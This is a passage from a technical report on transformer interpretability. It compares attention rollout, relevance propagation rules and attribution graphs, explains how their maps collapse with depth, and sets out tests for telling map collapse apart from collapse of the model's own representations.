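(I + εB_L) ⋯ (I + εB_1) = I + ε(B_1 + … + B_L) + terms of order ε² and higher.

The ε² terms come from routes with two attention steps. If each row of every B adds up to one, the terms beyond first order sum to (1 + ε)^L − 1 − Lε in each row. For ε = 0.01 and 12 layers, this is 0.007, compared with 0.12 for the first-order terms. The table shows how the balance between first-order and higher-order terms changes with ε in a 12-layer model. Standard rollout corresponds to ε = 1.

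| ε | Weight of the route with no attention steps | One-step routes' share of the remaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 56% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.3% |

When ε is small, the class token's map is roughly its own entry plus the sum of its rows in B_1 to B_L, so every layer has equal influence. Starting from a different token selects different rows. Apart from the identity, maps from different starting tokens differ about as much as the rows of the average B. Adding layers changes that average but no longer shrinks the differences through repeated multiplication.

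Small factors slow the forgetting, but they also almost remove the routes with two or more attention steps, which rollout was designed to follow.

The factors in Chefer and colleagues' method are probably close to the identity. The method rescales relevance to total 1 in each layer. If none of the relevance were negative, averaging over 12 heads would make each row sum of E at most a twelfth of the largest gradient. A user can check how close the factors are to the identity by comparing the row sums of E with 1.

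Another option is to make a map for each layer and add the maps together. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025) make each layer's map from the class token's attention, the patches' value vectors and a coefficient for each channel. The coefficients come from the class score, and negative ones become zero. This method doesn't multiply attention matrices, so it avoids contraction from layer to layer. However, like a raw attention map, the sum ignores how earlier layers blend the patches.

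### Factors that depend on the class

A map can remain specific to a class even when all rows of the product are the same and the starting row no longer matters. The method of Chefer and colleagues uses each class's gradients to compute a separate product, so each class has its own common row.

In the two-token example from the beginning of the report, suppose the attention matrices of inputs x and x′ now belong to the classes "dog" and "cat" for the same image. After 24 layers of rollout, switching the class changes the first token's share by 0.33, while switching the starting token changes it by only 0.02.

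The relevance part of the factor may be less reliable than the gradient. Chefer and colleagues pass relevance through linear layers using only the positive products of inputs and weights, much like the z⁺ rule. If this relevance no longer depends on the class by the time it reaches the lower layers, only the gradient still distinguishes the classes there.

A later variant by the same group drops the relevance and multiplies the gradient by the attention weight. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that this variant can attribute only in the positive direction, so it ignores evidence against the class. Keeping only the positive part also prevents opposing contributions from cancelling in later layers.

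### Contributions measured by length

GlobEnc and ALTI replace attention weights with measured contributions. Like Kobayashi and colleagues, both write a token's new vector as a sum of transformed vectors, T_i(x_1) + … + T_i(x_N), plus a constant. The skip connection is part of T_i(x_i), so it gets a measured weight instead of one half.

*GlobEnc* (2022) uses the lengths of the transformed vectors and includes the normalisation steps after both attention and the feed-forward network. The paper found that these two steps counteract each other, so including only one can distort the result. ALTI, by Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead measures how much closer each contribution brings the sum to y_i:

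c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖), with each row then rescaled to sum to one.

The double bars denote the sum of absolute entries. A contribution that points against the total gets a weight of zero. ALTI then multiplies the matrices across layers, as rollout does (*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, 2022).

These products are row-stochastic, so the earlier bounds apply unchanged. The measured mixing weights in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base were below 0.2, so the starting point's influence should still fade, but more slowly than in standard rollout. The layer matrices in both rules don't depend on the class, so the maps for two classes are identical at any depth.

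Lengths also discard the direction of a contribution. Suppose token a contributes the vector (3, 0) and token b contributes (0, 1). The "dog" score depends only on the first coordinate, and the "cat" score only on the second. A map based on lengths assigns 75% to token a for both classes, although the "dog" score comes entirely from token a and the "cat" score entirely from token b.

ALTI-Logit adds a class-specific start. As Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe it, the method first splits the score of a predicted token into signed contributions from each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. It divides the attention part among the tokens that the layer read and traces these shares to the input with ALTI matrices. It leaves the feed-forward contributions where they arise. The input map is

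g_1 + g_2 R_1 + g_3 R_2 + … + g_L R_(L−1),

where the row vector g_ℓ contains the signed shares from layer ℓ, and R_k is the product of the lowest k ALTI matrices.

If the rows of R_k are nearly equal to a common row v, each layer above layer k+1 adds approximately a multiple of v. The class can then change the size of these layers' contributions, but not their pattern across tokens. Contributions from the lowest layers pass through few matrices and can keep their detail. ALTI-Logit should therefore remain partly class-specific at any depth, although it loses token-level detail about what the upper layers read.

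### Keeping the signs

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) splits each token's representation into N vectors, one for the part that came from each input token, and never reduces these vectors to their lengths. Each layer updates them separately. The method holds attention weights and normalisation scales at their observed values and replaces each activation function with multiplication by the ratio of its output to its input. At the end, the classifier turns the vectors into signed scores for each class.

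In the example with vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1), this gives the whole "dog" score to token a and the whole "cat" score to token b. The disadvantage is memory use, since with 197 tokens and 768 channels, each layer needs about 30 million numbers to hold all the parts.

A backward pass can compute the same scores for one class without storing the parts. CP-LRP, a version of relevance propagation that Ali and colleagues introduced in 2022, does roughly this. It treats attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the value vectors. If CP-LRP uses the same ratios for activation functions as DecompX, the two methods differ only in how they treat biases.

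AttnLRP also sends relevance through the attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues divide the relevance of a matrix product equally between its two factors. The half that reaches the attention weights goes back through softmax by

R_i = x_i (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j),

where x_i is the attention score, s_i the softmax output and R′_i that output's relevance. It then splits equally again between queries and keys. This softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues compare the missing part to a bias, because softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

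Skip connections can make signed relevance very large. Chefer and colleagues give an example in which the two branches have the values eᵃ and 1 − eᵃ, which sum to 1. For a = 5, a relevance of 1 becomes about 148.4 on one branch and −147.4 on the other. They therefore rescale the two parts.

The growth is less worrying if we write each relevance as a value times a coefficient, R = x · c. Both branches then have the same coefficient as the output, 1. The skip connection is the identity, and a layer of CP-LRP or AttnLRP acts on the coefficients as I + J, where J has entries of both signs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form to compute relevance in a single backward pass with small changes to the ordinary derivatives, and Arras and colleagues derive this form for both rules.

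AttnLRP's equal split gives each attention step through a value vector half the weight it has in CP-LRP, so a route with six such steps has 1/64 of its CP-LRP weight. AttnLRP therefore gives more influence to routes that follow the skip connections, much like a rollout with a smaller α.

Two later papers extend these methods. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier rules ignore the positional encoding, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance of a token's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies propagation rules to the individual operations that the software records during a forward pass, so a new architecture doesn't need its own implementation. Neither extension removes the product of layers or makes it nonnegative.

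In the linear layers of vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues use the γ rule, which reduces noise by giving positive contributions extra weight. The table shows how several rules divide one unit of relevance when a neuron receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2.

| Rule | From 3 | From 1 | From −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed rule (LRP-0, CP-LRP) | 1.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| γ rule with γ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
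| z⁺ rule (the limit of large γ) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lengths | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| ALTI | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

As γ grows, the propagation rule in the linear layers approaches the z⁺ rule, which produced class-insensitive maps in convolutional networks. A large γ should therefore make a vision transformer's maps less class-specific as well as less noisy.

### Negative entries and rank one

It is tempting to conclude that a rule with negative entries can't forget its start. The cone argument and the bounds on κ do require nonnegative matrices, but signed products can collapse too. Consider

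M = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]].

After 12 layers, the rows of M¹² are (265,721, −265,720) and (−265,720, 265,721). Once rescaled, the two maps are almost the same except for their sign. M multiplies the direction (1, −1) by 3 and the direction (1, 1) by only 1, so the first direction soon dominates the second.

A theorem that Valery Oseledets proved in 1968 describes this effect for random matrices. It covers long products of matrices drawn from a stationary process, with entries of either sign, provided that very large matrices are rare enough. Each singular value of the product then grows or shrinks at its own exponential rate. If the largest rate exceeds the next, the rescaled product approaches rank one:

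R ≈ σuvᵀ,

where σ is the largest singular value and u and v are vectors of length one. As in the theorem of Sixt and colleagues, the start can then change only the map's size and sign. As layers accumulate on the output side, v settles down, and the layers nearest the input fix the pattern just as they do in rollout.

How fast a signed product approaches rank one depends on the gap between the growth rates of its two largest singular values. This gap has an exact formula when the matrix entries are independent and normal. With 2 × 2 matrices, each layer halves the ratio of the second singular value to the first on average. With d × d matrices, the gap is about 1/(2d) per layer when d is large. At a width of 768, the leading direction would gain less than 2% on the next one over 24 layers. Many weaker directions would still fade, since the middle-ranked singular value would fall below a thousandth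 of the largest. Signed products of this kind therefore lose detail long before they come close to rank one. Width does not slow the collapse of nonnegative products in this way, because averaging over many entries makes their rows more alike.

Trained layers are neither independent nor normal, so these figures don't predict the behaviour of a real model. Skip connections should slow the collapse further, because I + J multiplies all directions by similar amounts when J is small, and the small-factor expansion holds for signed matrices too. A rotation such as [[0.8, −0.6], [0.6, 0.8]] never collapses, because it preserves every length and angle. But collapse is a danger in practice as well as in theory, since the LRP-α2β1 maps converged in the convolutional networks of the previous section despite the rule's negative entries.

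Unlike collapse of the other products, collapse of the exact Jacobian would be a property of the model itself. The Jacobian contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and by the chain rule it is the product of the layers' Jacobians. If this product is close to σuvᵀ, a small change to the input at right angles to v barely affects any output. The gradients of all the classes then lie along one line because the model responds to small changes in only one direction, a conclusion that a collapsed rollout does not support.

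CP-LRP and DecompX lie in between. Their matrix products describe how a model would respond if its attention weights, normalisation scales and activation ratios stayed fixed, so a collapse may reflect this simplified model and not the original. AttnLRP changes the derivatives further by splitting relevance equally between the factors of each product.

An exact Jacobian can still give a poor explanation, because it describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, and removing a word is a large change. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, which is the main reason Achtibat and colleagues give for using other rules.

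### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain language models with graphs instead of heat maps. They replace the feed-forward networks with a trained substitute made of sparsely active units called features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The nodes of a graph are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate next tokens and the substitute's errors. An edge's weight is the activation of its source times the source's linear effect on the target, with attention patterns and normalisation fixed. Weights can be positive or negative, and the weights of the edges entering a feature add up to the input of its activation function.

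Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node to sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, with a row for each target, they compute

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I = A + A² + A³ + …,

which adds up paths of every length. They weight the rows of the candidate next tokens by the tokens' probabilities, and the result is each node's influence on the output. With the default settings, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which reduces the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

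This is another Markov chain. A walk starts at a candidate token drawn according to its probability and moves from each node to one of its sources until it reaches an input token or an error node. The graph has no cycles, so a node's influence is the probability that the walk visits it.

Walks from two candidate tokens can meet at a shared feature, after which they have the same distribution. The influence scores for the two tokens should therefore become more similar towards the input, and pruning might keep the same early features for both. Edges that span many layers and error nodes, where a walk can end early, limit this effect because they shorten the walks. The scores also use absolute values, so two features with edges of +5 and −5 into the same target each have a large influence score even though their effects cancel.

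Pruning removes nodes and edges but doesn't change the signs or weights of the edges that remain, so the graph can still show that a feature supports one token and suppresses another. To check for forgetting, a user could compute influence scores separately for two candidate tokens, rescale each token's scores to sum to one within each layer, and measure the total-variation distance between the two sets of scores at each layer.

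Ameisen and colleagues tested the scores by switching off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. Influence on the output predicted the change in the model's next-token probabilities better than direct edge weights or activations did. For effects of one feature on another, the rank correlation between influence and the measured change was 0.72. These tests support using the scores to choose nodes, but they don't compare influence across different outputs.

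The replacement model becomes less accurate across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed an 18-layer model, the resulting changes in the model and in its replacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8 one layer later, and lower in the layers above. This loss of accuracy would occur even if every path kept its starting point.

### Faithfulness comparisons

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues tested several kinds of product on the same models, which makes their results a useful baseline. They removed parts of the input, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output. A higher score is better, and a random ranking scores about zero.

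| Rule | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient × attention, multiplied across layers | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with the γ rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Rollout did worse than a random ranking on LLaMA 2-7B, a 32-layer decoder. We would expect this if its maps had collapsed towards the first token, since the next word usually depends more on recent text. The gradient-weighted product is also nonnegative, yet it came close to AttnLRP on the same task, so negative entries are not necessary for a good score in a deep decoder.

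For the vision transformer, switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP made much less difference than switching CP-LRP to the γ rule. This resembles the earlier result on VGG-16, where the z⁺ rule scored far higher than LRP-0 even though its maps ignored the class. The high scores in the table don't show that the maps differ between two classes in the same image.

By contrast, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that CP-LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is missing. The comparison used BERT-base, fine-tuned on two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB. AttnLRP had, however, done better in tests that insert or delete many tokens.

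They also switched between the two rules one layer at a time. Treating attention as constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in the early ones. They suspect the difference comes from the softmax step, because softmax spreads attention evenly when all scores are equal, and AttnLRP's rule assigns relevance to this default behaviour. The experiment varies the layer where a rule applies, but the model always has 12 layers.

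You et al. found another weakness in the equal split, which can make AttnLRP maps depend on how a programmer groups a calculation. For example, if x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, their product is 24. Computing it as (x₁x₂)x₃ gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one factor to zero changes the output by 24 in both cases. In a small image classifier without softmax, the two groupings also gave maps that were not fully correlated.

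Arras and colleagues tested attribution maps on a task with known answers. They had BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3 choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb in real sentences, explained the difference between the two scores, and checked whether the positive relevance fell on the verb's subject. A map that has forgotten its starting point should fail this test, because the test requires explaining a difference between two outputs. The three model families differ in training data and architecture as well as depth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

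Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested rollout on a 12-layer ViT-Tiny that classifies defects on semiconductor wafers. They replaced the most relevant pixels with zeros and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where lower is better. Over three training runs, rollout scored 0.211. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's last feature maps by class gradients, scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on three other networks.

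Each score depends on both the model and the method, so these scores don't show that rollout is the better method. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the prediction, scored about 0.1 on all the models, beating rollout on the same transformer. When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, the ranking of the model families reversed.

Such reversals are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A single faithfulness score is weak evidence for choosing a rule.

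None of these studies varies depth alone. Achtibat and colleagues also tested ViT-L, which has 24 layers instead of 12 but is wider too. A direct test would require training the same architecture at several depths and measuring each rule's faithfulness and the distance between its maps for different outputs.

### The rules side by side

The last column of the table contains predictions, not measurements.

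| Rule | Entries and scaling | Skip connection | Where the explained output enters | Prediction for a deep model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Nonnegative; rows sum to one | Fixed weight of 1/2 | Choice of row | Forgets its start; the lowest layers fix the map |
| Attention flow | Nonnegative capacities; no matrix product | Fixed capacity of 1/2 | Source of the flow | Scores can saturate and become the same for every start |
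| Gradient-weighted relevance (Chefer and colleagues) | Nonnegative; rows not rescaled | Identity | Choice of row and every factor | Forgets the row slowly if factors are near the identity; can stay class-specific afterwards |
| Summed layer maps (Liao and colleagues) | Sum over layers; negative channel coefficients set to zero | Through the channel coefficients | Coefficients in every layer | No contraction, but ignores earlier blending of tokens |
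| GlobEnc and ALTI | Nonnegative; rows sum to one | Measured | Choice of row | Forget the start, usually more slowly than standard rollout; never class-specific |
| ALTI-Logit | Signed start; nonnegative layers with rows that sum to one | Measured | Signed shares in every layer | Upper layers add only multiples of a common row |
| DecompX and CP-LRP | Signed; parts add up to the score, apart from biases | Identity | Classifier's weights for the class | Collapse if the model's response with fixed attention does |
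| AttnLRP | Signed; conserves relevance except at softmax and biases | Identity, in coefficient form | Class score | Depends on growth rates; a large γ brings it closer to the z⁺ rule |
| Pruning of attribution graphs | Absolute values; incoming edges sum to one | Included in the edges | Probabilities of the candidate tokens | Influence scores of different outputs grow alike towards the input; edges keep their signs |
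| Exact gradient | Signed; not rescaled | Identity | Class score | Collapses only if the model's local response does |

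## Testing a map and separating its collapse from the model's

How fast a deep map loses information about its starting point depends on the model's weights, so anyone who relies on such a map should test it on that model. The steps below are written for rollout, but most also work for other rules. Most need only the attention matrices from ordinary forward passes.

### Measure single inputs first

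The first step is to compute κ(R) separately for each of a few hundred inputs, then look at the median and range. A low value means the map depends little on its starting point.

Averaging the matrices over inputs before computing κ makes the result too low. In DINOv2-B, Rola found that κ ranged from 0.19 to 0.78 across the layers for attention matrices averaged over 512 images, while the median for single images ranged from 0.43 to 0.94. Averaging can also hide failures of the condition for an exact layer bound. In ViT-B/16, the averaged matrices satisfy this condition at layers 7 to 11, although 27% to 88% of the individual images fail it there.

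A high κ can also be misleading, because it may come from one unusual row, such as a register token's, or from weight that never left the starting token. Repeating the calculation on only the rows of interest, with that weight subtracted, rules out both causes.

### Change the start, then the input

The next test is to keep the input fixed and compare the maps of outputs that a user would want to tell apart, such as two words in a sentence. This checks whether the map has forgotten its start for the pairs that matter in practice, not just for the most distant pair. For relevance rules, where κ takes a lot of computation, one can test for forgetting by using random starts and measuring whether the maps converge in cosine similarity. If the class also enters the layer matrices, as in gradient-weighted methods, one should vary the row and the class separately. Otherwise, a difference between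 classes could hide that the choice of row no longer matters.

Attention sinks can distort this comparison. Suppose two maps each put 97% of their weight on the same sink and the remaining 3% on different words. Their total-variation distance is only 0.03, even though they share nothing but the sink. The comparison is therefore worth repeating with the sink's column removed and the rows rescaled. Heat-map software often stretches each map to the full colour range, which can cause the opposite error by making two nearly flat maps look very different.

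The next test keeps the start fixed and changes the input, to find out whether every input gets the same map. Image patches and table columns have fixed positions, so their maps are easy to compare. The same position in two different texts holds unrelated words, so for text it is better to change a few words of one text. The distance between maps from different inputs is most informative when compared with the distance between maps from different starts. In the deep two-token example, changing the input moved the map much more than changing the start did, so the map had lost only its dependence on the start.

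Maps for two inputs may be similar for a good reason, such as both inputs being photographs with an object in the centre. If the maps differ only because a sink has moved, the difference isn't informative.

### Replace the upper layers

We can test whether the map depends on the later layers by keeping the lowest k rollout factors and replacing the rest with factors from another input or with the identity. This changes the map by at most κ(R_k). If the map barely changes even for a small k, most of the model's layers have almost no influence on it.

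This matters only if those layers move information that the model uses. One can check this by forcing every token in the upper layers to attend only to itself. If the prediction stays the same, the map can leave out the attention in those layers with little loss.

Randomising the model's upper weights differs from replacing matrices in the product. The difference is small for plain rollout, but in a gradient-weighted method, new upper weights change the gradients at every layer below them. The map may then change completely, even though the upper matrices have almost no direct influence on the product.

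### Compare with an untrained model

Repeating these measurements on the same architecture with random weights, using several random seeds, separates what training produced from what the rule and the architecture produce by themselves. This control applies to all three kinds of forgetting. If κ is equally low before and after training, its low value is not evidence of anything the model learned. The κ values of the age-prediction models lack this control.

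A map can differ from the untrained model's map and still be a poor explanation. Untrained attention is close to uniform, so almost any training will change the map, whether or not the change is related to the prediction.

### Remove tokens and watch the output

All the tests so far compare maps with one another. To compare a map with the model's behaviour, one can remove the tokens the map ranks highest and record how much the output falls. The output should fall more than it does when the tokens are chosen at random or by a simple ranking, such as one that always puts the latest words first.

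A map can pass this test without depending on the class, as happened with the z⁺ rule on VGG-16, so the test needs a comparison between outputs. Suppose a picture contains a dog and a cat. The tester removes the patches that rank highest in the "dog" map and records the "dog" score, then restores them and records the "dog" score again with the top patches of the "cat" map removed. If the score falls equally in both cases, the maps contain no useful information about the difference between the two classes. The same method works for inputs. If removing the top patches from a different picture's map lowers the score just as much, the map's dependence on the input is of no practical use.

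Removal produces inputs unlike those the model saw in training, and the choice between blurring and blanking can reverse the results, as it did for the wafer images. Removal also misses redundant information. If two words both show that a subject is plural, removing either one may change nothing even though the model uses both.

### A collapsed map of a working model

An attribution map can lose its dependence on its starting point even when the model works well. The averaged rollout of DINOv2-L has κ = 0.0022, so its rows are almost identical. If the model mixed its tokens the way rollout does, every patch would have nearly the same vector. But Rola points out that DINOv2's developers had used its patch vectors for semantic segmentation, which labels the object at each pixel, and for estimating depth from a single image. Neither task would be possible if the patch vectors were interchangeable.

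The attention matrices are further evidence that the tokens in DINOv2-B did not all become alike. A token's attention row is computed from its own vector, so two tokens with the same vector would have the same row. If all the tokens had become alike in some layer, κ(A) would be close to zero there, but the lowest median κ(A) in any layer was 0.43.

Either the parts of the model that rollout omits or the actual weight of the skip connection must keep the patches distinct, though Rola doesn't determine which.

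A small example shows that the value and output projections alone could do it. Let two tokens, each described by a single number, attend equally to both. Each layer adds w times the average of the two numbers to each token, where w stands for the value and output projections. Both tokens receive the same update, so the difference between them never changes. Suppose they start at 3 and 1:

- If w = 1, as rollout assumes, the average doubles at each layer. After 12 layers the tokens are 8,193 and 8,191, which are almost the same relative to their size.
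- If w = −1/2, the average halves instead, and the tokens end at 1.0005 and −0.9995.

The rollout matrix is identical in the two cases, with κ(R) = 0.0002.

The representations can also collapse when the map does not. If every token attends only to itself and the projections flip the sign of its vector, the update cancels the vector, so every token's vector becomes zero, but R is still the identity and κ(R) = 1.

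We therefore need to measure a model's token vectors to find out whether it has collapsed. One way is to subtract the average vector from each one and divide the size of what remains by the size of the original vectors. The result is 0 when all the token vectors are identical.

### When representations do collapse

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) uses a ratio of this kind to study *rank collapse*, in which all tokens approach a common vector. It proves that collapse is extremely fast in attention networks without skip connections or feed-forward layers. When the tokens are similar, their attention rows differ by an amount proportional to the square of the differences between tokens. Averaging the tokens with these rows multiplies by the differences a third time, so each layer roughly cubes them. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.5 becomes 0.125, then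 0.002, then 0.000000007, whereas halving it at each layer would leave 0.06 after three layers. The proof requires small weights and small initial differences, but the paper's experiments showed collapse under much broader conditions.

When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from trained BERT, Albert and XLNet models, the tokens rapidly became alike. Their theoretical result about skip connections is much weaker, showing only that some weights keep the tokens apart, such as value matrices that are all zero, so that attention adds nothing.

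They also tested which routes through a network carry useful information. In six-layer networks trained on three small tasks, they made predictions using routes of only one length at a time. Routes with exactly one attention step reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65, while the longest did little better than guessing. In a six-layer model, standard rollout gives these one-step routes only 9% of its weight. The test may undervalue long routes, because the networks learned to use all their routes together, but it suggests that rollout puts much of its weight on the wrong routes.

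Dong and colleagues also argued that layer normalisation has no effect on rank collapse. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024), Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues found that this argument wrongly applies the scaling factors to the channels instead of the tokens. They constructed networks in which normalisation, with suitable value matrices, keeps the tokens apart.

In their simplest example, the first token attends only to itself and the second attends equally to both. After this averaging, the value matrix replaces each vector (a, b) with (a, wa + b), and normalisation rescales it to length 1. If w = 2 and the first token has settled at (0, 1), the second can stay at (−0.50, −0.87). Its average with (0, 1) is (−0.25, 0.07), the value matrix turns this into (−0.25, −0.43), and rescaling restores (−0.50, −0.87). The token representations therefore stay 150° apart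 at any depth, but the product of the attention matrices over L layers has κ = 2^−L, so a rollout would collapse onto the first token.

A third line of work adds skip connections. In *The asymptotic behavior of attention in transformers*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada (2024) treated the layers as a continuous process in which attention gradually moves the tokens across a sphere or an ellipsoid. They proved several theorems in which all the tokens converge, a state they call consensus. The table compares the assumptions behind these results. None of the results includes feed-forward networks.

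| Result | Skip connection | Normalisation | Value matrices | Who can attend to whom | Tokens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | No | No | Small | Everyone to everyone | Identical |
| Wu and colleagues | No | No | Products stay bounded | All can reach one common token, directly or through others | Identical |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Yes | Only rotate or reflect vectors | All can reach all others, directly or through others | Identical if the initial vectors are linearly independent |
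| Wu and colleagues | No | Yes | Suitably chosen | Causal mask | Can stay distinct, with any rank |
| Rodríguez Abella and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Identity | Everyone to everyone | Identical if all start in the same suitable hemisphere |
| Rodríguez Abella and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Identity | Causal mask | All move to the first token from almost any start |
| Rodríguez Abella and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Symmetric, the same at every depth; one head | Causal mask | Identical if all start in one of two hemispheres |
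| Rodríguez Abella and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Symmetric, changing with depth; one head | Causal mask | Close together if all start in a suitable hemisphere |

The value matrices account for much of the disagreement. An identity value matrix corresponds to w = 1 in the two-number example, where rollout describes the model best. With this matrix and a causal mask, the tokens converge to the first one, as the rollout map does. With other value matrices, attention can push tokens apart as well as pull them together.

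Several recent papers consider more general cases. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention* (2025) criticises earlier theories for relying on unrealistic assumptions about the weights. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) finds that tokens can also settle into two opposite groups, which survive a small disturbance, but a larger one can send all the tokens to a single point. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) concludes that all results to date suggest collapse, but notes that there is still no fully general analysis. Wu and colleagues' example is an exception, and *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) describes further stable clusters under a causal mask.

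### Depth in real models

Trained models seem to stop well short of complete collapse at their normal depth. Wu and colleagues ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each through BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. The matrix of token vectors kept its full rank, but the vectors grew more similar in direction. They still aren't interchangeable, because later computations can remove the shared direction and use the remaining differences.

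In *Consensus is all you get*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada (2025) tested much greater depths by repeatedly feeding a model's output back in as its input. They did this with GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B on 100 random prompts of 200 tokens. The tokens converged even with the feed-forward networks in place. Some runs with random weights went to 2,000 layers, compared with 48 in GPT-2 XL. Looping also gives a trained model inputs it never received in training, so the experiment is weak evidence about the model at its normal depth.

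Collapse does come with worse results in one vision model, VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from many pictures. *Analyzing the Mechanism of Attention Collapse in VGGT from a Dynamics Perspective* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that beyond a few hundred pictures, the model's attention matrices become nearly rank one and its token vectors almost line up. The reconstruction error then grows faster than the number of pictures. Merging redundant tokens delays the collapse. The paper's mathematical explanation omits skip connections and normalisation, so the token vectors and the growing error are better evidence that the model itself is failing.

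### What the common row can still show

Once a rollout map no longer depends on its starting point, it contains only the common row v, which can still be useful as a summary of the input, much like TokenRank.

The age-prediction models are good for examining it. Their only output depends on the average of all the final token vectors, so the natural start is a uniform distribution over the tokens. The map for that start is v, whether or not the rows have become alike, so forgetting the start does no harm here.

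The models' accuracy also didn't drop as κ fell. Biccari and colleagues report that R², the share of the variation in age that the model explains, stayed between 0.68 and 0.70 from 3 layers to 20, with no clear trend. Like DINOv2-L, these models still worked when their rollout was nearly rank-one.

To see whether training shapes the common row, they measured the sum of absolute differences between v and a uniform distribution. The sum was 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models and about 0.018 in untrained ones. On average, a variable's share differed from an even share by about 15% in trained models and 2% in untrained ones. Training clearly changes the row but leaves it fairly flat.

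In the untrained models, the distance was almost the same at every depth, and it was 0.018272 in every model with 9 or more layers. We would expect this if the deeper models began with the same random lower layers as the shallower ones, because the layers nearest the input determine the map.

They then compared the ranking of the 72 variables in v with one from GradientExplainer, which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. Shapley values divide a prediction among the variables according to how much it changes, on average, when each variable becomes known. The two rankings shared 50% to 78% of their top six variables, depending on depth, compared with about 8% for two random rankings. But the rank correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero.

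These findings are compatible because a few shared variables at the top have little effect on the full correlation. If two rankings agreed on four of the top variables and were otherwise random, their correlation would be about 0.15. Small differences in a flat row also make the middle of the ranking unreliable. Rollout rankings from different training runs had correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.80, lower than GradientExplainer's.

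Biccari and colleagues also prove a limited link between the two measures. In a linear model where a fixed rollout matrix R does all the mixing and the variables are independent with mean zero, a variable's average absolute Shapley value is at most the product of its column sum in R, its typical size and the largest output weight. A variable with a small column sum must therefore have a small effect, but one with a large column sum can have a small effect too. If all the rows of R equal v, the model multiplies variable j by v_j times the sum of the output weights, so v correctly ranks variables of equal typical size. The near-zero correlation suggests that the trained transformers are far from this linear case, and Biccari and colleagues don't use the result to explain the overlap among the top variables.

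They are cautious about the rest of the study too. It covers one group of people and three training runs per depth, and the top-six overlap depends on the choice of six. The variables that ranked high after training included albumin and LDL cholesterol, which both have known links to health, but they regard this only as a plausibility check. Their second, synthetic dataset has no known correct ranking. Above all, they did not change the highly ranked variables to see whether the predictions changed, so the study doesn't establish that the common row identifies the variables the models rely on. The row comes from a rollout averaged over the whole test set, and the published figures don't show how much it varies from person to person.
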